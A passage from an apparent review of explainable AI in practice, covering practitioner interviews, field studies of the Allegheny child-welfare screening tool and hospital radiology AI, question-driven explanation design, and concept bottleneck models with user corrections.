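None of the three studies reports how many devices explain their outputs. Windecker and colleagues recorded many characteristics of each device, including whether surgeons implant it and whether it follows the standard format for medical images, but not whether it comes with an explanation or who helped design one. A device whose developers spent months with radiologists before writing any software would look the same in these counts as one whose developers had never met a radiologist. The records therefore support the claim that companies seldom report testing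 AI devices with people, but not that companies seldom consult users about explanations, though that may also be true.

Sivakumar and colleagues also warn that the FDA's summary documents vary in completeness and may underreport testing. Their review leaves out tools that need no FDA clearance, and all three studies cover only medicine.

Article 13 could eventually produce better records. From August 2028, the instructions for an AI medical device in the EU will have to describe, where applicable, its ability to explain its output and the technical measures that help users interpret it. A reviewer could then count the devices that offer explanations and record what kind they offer. Collecting the instructions would take some work because Europe has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices, as Windecker and colleagues point out. The reviewer would still not learn who had shaped the explanations,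 since Article 13 does not require the instructions to include that.

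## Interviews with developers and studies of systems at work

Papers and product records seldom show whom a bank's data scientists consult before they build a credit model, so researchers have interviewed developers and watched people use finished systems.

### Who receives explanations inside companies

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organizations used explanations. The most common recipients were machine learning engineers, who used explanations to look for faults before releasing a model. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common.

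Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations mostly do not reach end users. This is slightly too strong, because their definition of an end user includes anyone who consumes a model's output or makes decisions based on it, such as a loan officer. Of the eight selected cases they list, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the model affected. For example, at one firm that explained credit models for lenders, risk analysts checked SHAP-style attributions before launch and loan officers could see them afterwards. Applicants could not see them, but customer support staff could use them to answer questions.

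For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including 17 data scientists and machine learning engineers. They found that developers often worked with domain experts. Four participants in banking and finance stressed the value of getting business analysts' views early, when choosing a credit model's inputs. One would go through lists of the available data with a client and ask which variables ought to matter. Developers also worked with domain experts to choose test cases for which everyone knew how the model should behave.

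These findings are compatible with those of Bhatt and colleagues. The analysts supplied knowledge and helped test the model, but an analyst can do both without anyone asking what a loan officer needs to see when the model rejects a customer. According to the head of AI at one bank, loan officers wanted explanations that would help them turn declined loans into accepted ones. A bank might have good reasons not to give them everything they want, since loan officers have an interest in lending more.

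Both samples probably make companies look more attentive to explanations than they were. Hong and colleagues started with acquaintances, asked them to suggest others, and looked for people who had experience with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results. Most of the organizations that described their use of explanations to Bhatt and colleagues belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. In addition, nearly all the interviewees built, managed or studied models, so their accounts of users were second-hand.

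### Engineers misread explanations too

If engineers are the main recipients of explanations, the tools should at least work for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers trained a model to predict income from altered census records. One alteration changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at that age. Each participant explored the model with either SHAP or a generalized additive model, an inherently interpretable model that shows each input's effect as a separate curve.

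On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Ten of the 11 participants saw that a model trained on 1994 records might not work today, which was one of two problems that were not hidden in the data. The other four were faults in the data, and participants found them in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the spike at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

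Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important, which is close to a placebo explanation. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Few in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool.

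Every group used a tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. Most of the 11 participants also hardly knew the dataset. Someone who handled census records every day might have questioned the spike immediately, which is a good reason to show such charts to a domain expert as well as an engineer.

### Studies since 2025

Recent surveys of practitioners are scarce. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents said they had wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Half had worked for domain experts, which could mean that explanations now reach people other than developers more often than they did in 2019. However, the sample was mostly academic, so it is weak evidence of what companies do.

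Other recent studies try to make it easier for requirements engineers, who specify what software has to do, to write requirements for explanations. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), six practitioners wrote three such requirements by hand with a guideline and three with a software tool, while researchers timed them. The tasks were based on needs expressed in app reviews. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) used 58 reviews of the music app Spotify. Eight requirements engineers judged handwritten and AI-generated requirements, and 14 end users, recruited partly from friends and family, judged the resulting explanations.

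Reviews are an easy way to learn what users want to know, but a nurse is unlikely to review her hospital's risk score. These studies also test ways of writing requirements, so they don't show whether companies consult users more than they used to. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* reports that there is still no standard way to find out what explanations end users need.

Outside medicine, *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) compares the views of software providers and dairy farmers. A shortage of research on how end users receive the explanations that developers build into real systems prompted the study. The shortage also makes it hard to tell whether practice has changed since 2019.

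### Why teams leave users out

A company may keep explanations from users, or it may fail to ask users what they need. The interviews mostly explain the first.

Several organizations told Bhatt and colleagues that domain experts had to check explanations before anyone else saw them, partly because a model may rely on accidental correlations. One company's detector for raised cheeks, for example, looked at the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile. Other explanations took too long to compute. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their predicted risk, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same few unusual customers, who influenced everyone's result. Three organizations raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal something about the model or the people in its training data. These are organizations' accounts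 of their own behavior, and a company might rather mention slow software than admit that it fears customer complaints.

The evidence on why users are not consulted is weaker. Chen and colleagues listed obstacles for medical imaging, but these are their own opinion, because they reviewed papers and did not ask the developers. Kaur and colleagues add that studies with users require expertise in both machine learning and human-computer interaction, and that a realistic task can easily become too long for participants. This is also opinion, though they had just run such a study.

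Interviews support the claim that there is a knowledge gap. Developers told Hong and colleagues about a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they found it hard to tell what other people did not know. Hong and colleagues attribute this to "many" participants but identify only two of the 22.

| Reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| Experts have little time | Opinion about design work; field observation of time pressure in radiology |
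| Research with users needs ethics approval | Opinion |
| Developers and users know little about each other's work | Opinion, supported by interviews in Hong and colleagues |
| Developers lack training in design | Opinion |
| Researchers can publish without consulting users | Inference from published papers |
| Explanations are unreliable, slow or a risk to privacy | Interviews in Bhatt and colleagues, about showing explanations to users |
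| Staff might manipulate the system | A decision by Allegheny County, described below |

Ethics approval is not always an obstacle. Review boards approved the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues and the observations by Kaur and colleagues, although a study of data scientists is easier to approve than one of patients. A better way to weigh these reasons would be to ask teams that built explanations without consulting users why they had not consulted them.

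### A child-welfare score without reasons

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) states that domain experts rarely take part in designing AI systems, but it cites another paper for this claim and gives no count.

Since 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. If a report scores 18 or more, a supervisor who wants to dismiss it has to go through an override process.

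For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Their tool scored reports using administrative records, but the workers also knew what callers had told them. One score seemed to be high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Other high scores seemed to come from parents in a dispute who kept reporting each other. Workers also investigated one report with a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data.

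The screen showed only a number or a message that an investigation was mandatory. Most workers knew very little about which factors the tool used or how much each counted. The county had published documents about the model online, but it told its workers little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers found other ways to learn about the tool. They guessed scores before running it and discussed surprising results. Some left a family member out, ran the tool, then put that person back and compared the scores. They worked out many of the factors correctly but also made mistakes. Several believed that adding people to a report raised the score, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight. Keeping the factors secret did not fully prevent manipulation. One worker was careful not to enter too many types of allegation if that might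 raise the score unfairly.

One screener suggested showing the three factors that most influenced the score. This would have helped in the case of the jailed father, because a worker who saw that his record strongly influenced the score could have discounted it. Without such a list, workers may know an important fact but cannot tell whether the score already reflects it.

But a list of factors would not have settled a more basic disagreement about time frame. Workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool made predictions about the next two years. Its designers chose the longer period to complement the workers' focus on immediate danger. Some workers accepted this idea but did not know how to combine the two judgments, and others thought long-term predictions had no place in their decisions. Asking workers beforehand would probably have exposed the disagreement, but the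 county might still have chosen the same target.

Some workers followed the score against their own judgment because they believed managers were watching how often they overrode it. One screener said the tool had never changed a recommendation, but then changed one because the score was high while a researcher was watching, which interviews alone would have missed. But some workers valued the score when they were unsure or worried about their own biases, for example in judging a dirty house.

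Workers could send comments on the tool, but several got replies that they found unhelpful or dismissive. The county did act on at least one request, adding the type of allegation to the model in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect what callers had reported. CSDA's *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, a summary of an article on the tool, presents it as an example of human-centered design and gives some of the credit to the agency's leadership. This does not necessarily contradict Kawakami and colleagues, since an agency can prepare carefully for a new tool and still give its daily users only a number.

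Kawakami and colleagues observed only 21 decisions with the tool, all by workers in one office who had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching. No group used a version with explanations, so the study cannot show that explanations would have led to better decisions, or whether the tool itself did good or harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* similarly separates the perceived effects of such tools from their actual effects. The workers' skepticism may have been useful. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by researchers on a related study, reports that workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores.

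### Three AI tools in one radiology organization

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) compared three departments of a large US teaching hospital, each with its own AI tool, whereas the Allegheny study covered only one system. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. Where a tool was available, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at its result. None of the tools' results came with reasons, and each tool's results differed from the radiologists' opinions in most of the cases observed.

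| Diagnosis | What the tool showed | What radiologists could check it against | Did they use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Detailed cross-sections with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Regularly |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Eight views, earlier images and health records, in under three minutes on average | Seldom |
| Bone age | An age in years and months, and whether it was normal | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook | Seldom |

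The lung radiologists made good use of their tool without any explanation. When it marked a spot they had not considered suspicious, they zoomed in, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One accepted two of three new marks and rejected the third. Another recognized two marks as normal parts of the bone. They thought the extra time worthwhile because the tool sometimes found nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) that they had missed.

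The breast radiologists often knew things that the marks did not seem to reflect. One dismissed a mark because earlier images showed that the mass had been there for years. They could not see why the tool had marked one speck of calcium but not others that looked identical. With more than 100 patients a day each, they usually glanced at the marks and moved on. An explanation takes time to read, so it might not have changed much in this department. Lebovitz and colleagues similarly argue that explanations may enable professionals to engage with a tool but do not guarantee that they will.

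Several of the radiologists who assessed bone age gave less weight to the wrist bones, because these develop less predictably than the fingers, and wanted to know whether the tool did the same. When radiologists disagreed with the tool, they could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, and they seldom changed their minds.

Part of the problem was that radiologists assigned ages in whole years, while the tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months", which they did not know how to interpret. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. They could still have disagreed often about the exact age, since two nearby bone ages can both be normal for the same child. Showing a prototype to a few pediatric radiologists might have exposed the mismatch, though the study does not establish whether the developers had done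 so.

A leader of AI research at the hospital thought that tools needed no explanation as long as users could see that they performed well. The radiologists' behavior counts against this, because all three tools had good published results and two departments mostly ignored them. However, the departments differed in their images, workloads and tools, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. According to its developers' published material, the bone-age algorithm could produce saliency maps, which might have answered the question about the wrist. The hospital had not installed this feature, so the study offers no evidence on whether the maps would have helped.

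The study also has no long-term patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether ignoring the tools was a mistake. One patient had to return for more breast imaging because of an area the tool had not marked, and a second radiologist then judged the area benign. The tool may well have been right not to mark it, but only long-term follow-up could confirm that.

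## Projects that designed explanations with their users

Some teams have shown users sketches of a planned screen, or asked for their questions before there was anything to sketch.

### Starting from users' questions

The most detailed procedure grew out of a question bank that Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled with the help of 20 designers. In *Questioning the AI*, they started with existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each one could answer. They added questions about a system's data, performance and output, and put the resulting nine categories on cards. They then interviewed design practitioners at IBM. Before seeing the cards, each designer listed questions that users of their product asked.

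The interviews produced 170 user questions. More than a quarter of them (46) did not fit the nine categories, which the researchers had built largely around existing methods. The team set aside 22 of these, such as a request for an article summary, because they did not apply to AI products in general. It sorted the other 24 into five new forms and added them to the bank. The questions came from designers rather than directly from users, and most of the products were business tools for analysis or decision support.

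Designers told the team that they struggled to match what users needed with what the algorithms could do. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, address this with a procedure in four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they want to know about the system, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
2. They sort the questions into categories, decide which categories matter most and make a separate list of what users hope to achieve.
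3. Designers and engineers choose a technical method for each of the main categories.
4. They build a prototype, compare it with the list of users' aims and revise it, preferably with users' feedback.

Step 2 needs a separate list because people can ask the same question for different reasons. One designer in the IBM interviews worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. To decide what to do next, its users asked why a delivery would be late. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. An explanation that ranked the causes by size would answer that question but not show which causes they could act on.

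### A hospital risk score

In 2020 a technology company was working with a large hospital on a model to predict adverse events such as unplanned hospital stays. Its team tried out the four steps by interviewing nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers first asked how participants currently assessed risk and how an AI system might help, then what they would want to know about its predictions. Together, the participants came up with 54 questions.

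All nine participants asked why a patient had a given risk. Six asked what they could do to lower it, five asked about the training data, and four asked about the model's performance. The questions about data surprised the team. Participants were apparently worried that the model had learned from patients unlike their own. Those who asked about performance wanted to know the model's limits, such as which patients it worked less well for, rather than the usual accuracy figures.

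The team answered "why" with a ranking of the patient's risk factors. To show what would lower the risk, engineers chose an algorithm that searches for the changes to a patient's data that would alter the prediction most. The first design listed these changes as "risk factors to eliminate", with each one's effect on the score. The list included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. Designers remembered that a participant had asked for plausible suggestions and had said it was no use calling everyone born in July.

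The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting factors they considered unchangeable. With advice from healthcare experts, the team linked many of the remaining factors to something a doctor could do. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" led to programs that help people quit.

This was a clear improvement, partly because the list became more practical. The other reason is that the algorithm finds changes that would lower the *predicted* risk, and these might do nothing for the patient. The medical case for a vaccine comes from vaccine research, so a link to a clinical guideline gives the doctor a much better reason to act than the model's score does.

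The team answered the questions about performance less well. Engineers doubted that they could describe the model's limitations in a way that was both useful and generally true, so the team displayed the model's uncertainty next to each prediction. This helps doctors spot doubtful cases, but it doesn't show which groups of patients the model handles badly. A model can also report low uncertainty when it is wrong about types of patients that were rare in its training data.

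The company had chosen a neural network for its performance before the interviews, so users had no say in whether to use a model they could interpret directly. Designers later tested a prototype with the same nine people, but the paper omits the results and the final system for proprietary reasons. It shows how the interviews changed the screen, but not whether doctors found the new version more useful.

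### The nurse's questions

A team following these steps would ask the nurse what she wants to know when the alert appears for the ward patient with a 28% risk of deterioration. The questions below are invented, and the answers mostly follow Liao and colleagues' guide for matching questions to methods.

| Type of question | What the nurse asks | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | What is behind the 28%? | A feature attribution such as SHAP |
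| Why not | Why isn't it still 12%, as it was this morning? | An attribution that compares this morning's readings with the current ones |
| How to change it | What would bring the risk down? | A counterfactual explanation restricted to things that staff can change |
| What if | What if the lactate reading is a laboratory error? | A new prediction with a different lactate value |
| Performance | How certain is the 28%? | An uncertainty range |
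| Data | Did the model learn from patients like mine? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What should I do at 28%? | Instructions for using the score on this ward |

The attribution in the hospital example answers only the first question. The developer can answer the second with very little extra work by using this morning's readings as the baseline instead of the ward average. The contributions then have to sum to 28 − 12 = 16 points. Lactate might account for 12 of these and heart rate for 4. Age no longer appears because it hasn't changed since this morning.

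Some of her questions don't belong in the table. She needs a chart of past readings to see whether lactate is rising, and the medical record or a colleague who knows the patient to find out whether a fast heart rate is normal for him. Liao and colleagues offer their guide only as a suggestion and expect some answers to lie outside it. In a second project, on crime analysis, users had to configure their own models and asked about that process, which the question bank did not cover.

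### How well a team knows its users

Teams can spend anywhere from an afternoon to several years learning about their users. Chen and colleagues found no formative user research in 68 papers on medical imaging. In their INTRPRT guideline, they propose a way to grade a team's effort to study its users. The name stands for six themes: incorporation of users, interpretability, target users, reporting, prior knowledge and the medical task.

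The guideline first asks developers to specify the clinical situation and the end users. They then justify their choice of explanation or transparent model and rate the evidence that it will suit those users. Next, they check that the model they plan to build matches this justification, and they decide how to present the information. The evidence has four levels:

- **Level 0:** The developer has not investigated the users.
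- **Level 1:** The developer studies users once, for example with a survey, and does not go back to check the conclusions with them.
- **Level 2:** The developer relies on vetted public knowledge, such as clinical guidelines or large published studies of similar systems.
- **Level 3:** Developers and users exchange feedback throughout development.

A developer who gives nurses a SHAP chart because SHAP is popular is at level 0. The developer reaches level 1 by sending the nurses one questionnaire, and level 3 by returning with prototypes and revising them. The team that worked on adverse events also reached level 3, because it showed its prototype to the people it had interviewed and used their feedback.

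Chen and colleagues rank reading a clinical guideline above asking nurses. They worry that a developer who asks only once may ask irrelevant questions or get biased answers, and that neither side will have a chance to notice. That concern is reasonable for a survey, but a published guideline seldom covers what a nurse needs to know about a model, so a few good conversations may be more useful for designing explanations.

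The order of the levels is also a judgment. The review had no formative research to examine, so it could not show that projects at level 3 produce better explanations than those at level 2.

### When users ask for something else

A project at the University of Siegen in Germany reached level 3, although its prototype contained no specific XAI technique. *Designing a human-centered AI solution with radiologists to improve prostate cancer diagnosis* (Plinz-Saßmannshausen, Ontika and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 13 radiologists between 2021 and 2024. The researchers began by watching radiologists and other staff at work in 11 sessions of three to five hours each. They also held 11 interviews.

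The researchers saw radiologists measure the prostate by hand on MRI scans, calculate its volume on a pocket calculator or phone, and mark suspicious areas on a pre-printed map. They drew up seven main requirements, none of which was for the AI to explain how it reached a result. The AI had to find the prostate, outline its zones, detect possible tumors, rate them on the standard five-point scale, calculate the prostate's volume, help standardize reports, and let radiologists give feedback on its results.

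Radiologists, AI developers, designers and researchers then sketched possible screens together in an online workshop. One group's sketch included an option to explain the rating of each suspicious area. The later prototypes instead drew the AI's outlines on the scan, where a radiologist could check them by eye and correct or delete them. Eight radiologists tried one or both of two prototypes while thinking aloud, and the team revised the design as the radiologists commented.

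Most of them wanted to look at a scan briefly before seeing the AI's opinion, so the second prototype had a switch to turn the AI on and off. One radiologist could not tell which entry in the list matched a marked area on the scan. He also suggested listing the largest areas first, the order in which he would examine them, and the final version did so. Another wanted a different color for each area to tell them apart. The team added the colors, but two other radiologists thought they showed how severe the cancer was.

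The Siegen radiologists had plenty of opportunity to say what they needed, and their requests were mostly about measuring, reporting and correcting. This is not enough to conclude that radiologists do not want explanations. The team did not offer them one to accept or reject, and the radiologists could check the outlines against the scan, like the lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

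The paper describes the resulting design as accurate and explainable, but the study did not test either quality. The first prototype had no live connection to the AI, and the team used image-editing software to place the AI's results on the screen. In the sessions, the radiologists did find the design easy to use and close to the way they already worked.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao and colleagues had reported similar comments from designers about doctors. One designer, who worked on a medical imaging product, said that adding explanations made the product fit less smoothly into doctors' work, and that doctors cared most about avoiding interruptions. Another said that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around that decision. Both designers may have been right about their users, but neither comment comes from a doctor.

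Users may also want information that the model does not have. For *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imaginary tool that recommends prices for cloud software. In one scenario, a seller studies the technical explanations, accepts the recommended price and loses the client to a competitor. The model may have lacked information about the client's budget, for example, but other sellers might have learned about such limits from earlier deals. The researchers therefore designed a screen that shows what colleagues did with past recommendations, who they were, and when and why they did it.

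On the ward, a screen like this might show the nurse that a colleague examined the patient an hour ago and thought the fast heart rate was due to pain. This could be more useful than another chart of the model's inputs, although it could also pass on the colleague's mistake. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later overview by Liao and Varshney, cites the study as demonstrating that such information could help users make better-informed decisions, but interviews about an imaginary tool cannot establish that.

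### Choosing from a list

Many teams already have a few explanation methods in mind when they first meet users. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, chose three and asked 15 German healthcare professionals (12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) to compare them. This is testing rather than co-design, but the tool is still in development, so the answers could influence it.

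The tool predicts decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. Participants looked at one patient's result with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios and a short rule called an "anchor". The rule gave conditions on two blood values under which the model predicts a high risk.

Twelve of the 15 participants liked SHAP best, two preferred the rule and one preferred the counterfactuals. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and referrals, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share who prefer SHAP could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

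Their comments are more useful to a designer than the ranking. They found the bars quick to read, but some wanted to see normal ranges and how the values had changed over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. The nurse's question about the 12% from this morning was essentially the same.

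Six participants mistook the three counterfactual scenarios for a series of readings over time, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Others understood the table but objected to its contents. The scenarios changed NT-proBNP, a marker of heart strain that doctors cannot adjust directly. One cardiologist feared that a scenario with higher hemoglobin could prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

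The team working on adverse events had a similar problem six years earlier. An algorithm that looks for changes in the numbers doesn't account for what a doctor can safely change unless someone builds in those limits. Developers should therefore expect this problem in any medical counterfactual and ask clinicians for the limits before showing them a prototype.

Eight of the 15 wanted more than one kind of explanation. Haas and colleagues propose showing the SHAP chart by default, with the counterfactuals one click away and the rule available where a simple threshold is useful. Researchers already combine methods fairly often. *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Suffian, Stepin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 75 papers, 49 of which applied, devised or evaluated explanations. Of these, 37% combined feature attributions with counterfactuals. The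 figure does not show how many did so because users had asked.

The clinicians' approval of SHAP also calls for caution. Ten of them said the chart agreed with their own view of the case, and one was pleased that it put first the marker they would have guessed. This agreement makes the explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. The model was trained on a dataset of only 173 records, and Haas and colleagues state that it is not adequate for clinical use.

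### Objections to consulting users

Users cannot always say what they need. The clinicians in the cerebral palsy project could not, even when shown mock-ups. In the interviews about adverse events, each participant came up with 3 to 12 questions, and the one who came up with 12 had worked extensively with AI. A nurse who has never used a prediction model may ask only three because she doesn't know what else she could ask.

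This is a good objection to relying on interviews, but developers have other ways to learn about users. The Siegen team discovered the calculators and paper maps by watching radiologists work. Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a prompt, or showing people a scenario or rough prototype when a system is too unfamiliar to discuss in the abstract. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a method by Eiband and colleagues that relies less on users' requests. Researchers find out how users think the system works, compare this with how experts say users should understand it, and design the explanation to close the gap. The method can reveal a misunderstanding that no user would have reported, though it depends on the experts being right about what users should know.

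Users' suggestions can also make a design worse. A radiologist asked for colors, and the colors misled two of his colleagues. The Siegen team found this out only because it tested the design again after changing it, which is a good reason for the repeated exchanges of level 3.

A second objection is that a few experts may not represent everyone else. Before the interviews with heart specialists, two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, checked that the patient case and the explanations were clinically plausible. One participant nevertheless objected that a sodium value of 155 "would be incompatible with life". The two reviewers may have read the table as an illustration of the model, while the participant may have read it as advice about a patient.

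The other samples had gaps too. Four of the nine people interviewed about adverse events came from the technology company. Only two of the 15 heart specialists were nurses, so the study provides little evidence about whether nurses would prefer the same display. The Siegen radiologists disagreed about whether the volume of a suspicious area mattered, what the report should contain and how to use color. Some suggested adjustable settings, which would help with these differences but not with needs that nobody in the sample mentioned.

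Teams can also consult users in name only. Liao and colleagues allow a team with little access to users to go through the question bank and decide for itself which questions apply. This is a sensible way to prepare a first draft, but a team could complete all four steps this way without meeting any users and still call its design user-centered.

Participant counts can be similarly misleading. The Siegen workshops had 31 participants, but only three were radiologists. Twenty were master's students, who produced four of the six workshop prototypes. The paper states this openly, and radiologists tested the later versions. It also reports that some radiologists found the design exercises hard to understand and questioned their purpose, so even the three who attended may have contributed less than their attendance suggests.

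A change that a team can trace to a user's comment is a better sign of real involvement. The vaccine link and the reordered list are both changes of this kind, while the heart specialists' comments have so far led only to a proposal. None of these projects built a comparison version without consulting users, so it is unclear how much consultation improved the result. But consultation did expose faults, such as impossible advice and a misread table, that a formal measure of faithfulness would not have detected.

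## Technical experiments that build in users' knowledge and corrections

Clinicians' comments changed what the adverse-event tool displayed, but the company had already chosen the tool's neural network. Engineers can also build people's knowledge into a model or into the calculation that produces its explanations. *The Role of Human Knowledge in Explainable AI* covers this use, along with collecting such knowledge and judging explanations by it.

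Many of these experiments involve no people. A program looks up the correct value in the dataset and enters it as if it were an expert's correction. This shows how much flawless corrections could help, but not whether busy experts, such as nurses, would make them.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates properties that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those properties alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that estimates ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. Another estimates 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing color, and uses them to identify which of 200 species it belongs to.

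The first part of the model, g, turns the input x into concepts, and the second part, f, turns the concepts into a prediction, f(g(x)). Training requires cases labeled with both the outcome y and the true concepts c₁ to c_k. In the joint version, the training procedure adjusts both parts together to minimize the sum, over all cases, of

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The first term penalizes a wrong outcome and the second penalizes wrong concepts. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concepts count.

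Suppose the hospital model worked this way, with two concepts and invented numbers. It puts the probability that the patient's lactate is rising at 0.9, and the probability that his heart rate is unusually fast for him at 0.9 as well. The second part of the model calculates the log-odds of deterioration, which convert directly into a probability:

log-odds = −2.2 + 0.8 × (rising lactate) + 0.6 × (unusually fast heart rate).

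This gives log-odds of −2.2 + 0.72 + 0.54 = −0.94, or a risk of 28%. The nurse knows that this patient's heart always beats fast, so she sets the second concept to 0. The log-odds fall to −1.48 and the risk to 19%. A SHAP chart would have shown her that heart rate was raising the score, but it would not have let her correct the score.

Suppose the same patient was in the training data and did not deteriorate. With the usual logarithmic loss, the outcome term is 0.33 and the concept terms total 2.41 before weighting by λ, nearly all of it from the wrong heart-rate concept. If λ is 1, correcting that concept would greatly reduce the loss. If λ is 0.01, the concept terms add only 0.02, so training can leave the concept wrong whenever that helps predict the outcome.

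The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On a four-level scale of arthritis, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predictions for two of the ten x-ray findings with the values in the dataset, the arthritis error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in this test, and the values came mostly from one radiologist's earlier readings. The team notes that studies with people would be needed to show that radiologists benefit from working with the model.

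Correct information can also make such a model worse. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with λ at 0.01, entering the true concepts slightly increased its error. The number labeled "bone spurs" may carry other information that the second part of the model has learned to use, and that a correction would remove. Researchers call this leakage, and a radiologist would see a plausible list of findings with or without it. A similar problem arises in the text classifiers that Jacovi and Goldberg examined, where the choice of highlighted words could encode the decision.

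Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule out such problems. Two of the x-ray models had similar accuracy on both concepts and grades, but one gained much less from corrections. A version whose second part was trained on the true concepts gained the most when all ten concepts were corrected, but it was slightly less accurate without corrections. A developer choosing between the versions therefore needs to know how often users will make corrections.

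### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could adjust each estimate with a slider.

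Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders. Their changes generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. All 12 had both the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show how they would have done with only the model's diagnosis or without AI.

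Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues think the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. If so, a doctor could correct the sign she considers decisive and see no change in the diagnosis, though she would learn that the model gives that sign less weight than she does.

They also think the sliders helped doctors judge how far to trust the model, which was right on 70% of the images. Doctors agreed with its first diagnosis on 66% of the images where they made a change and on 82% of the rest. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, so their disagreement may have led to the changes rather than resulted from them.

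In a second experiment, 104 laypeople played blackjack with an AI adviser. Of the 52 who had sliders, 23 used them. Their changes tended to make the more accurate adviser's suggestions worse, which is unsurprising because it already had 99.8% of the concepts right. Furby and colleagues classed 73 of the 84 changes to that adviser as something other than simple error correction, such as trying different values to see what happened.

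*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with 705 laypeople recruited online. Some sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and the others sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Everyone judged ten items, and the AI was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support.

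| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| AI's answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
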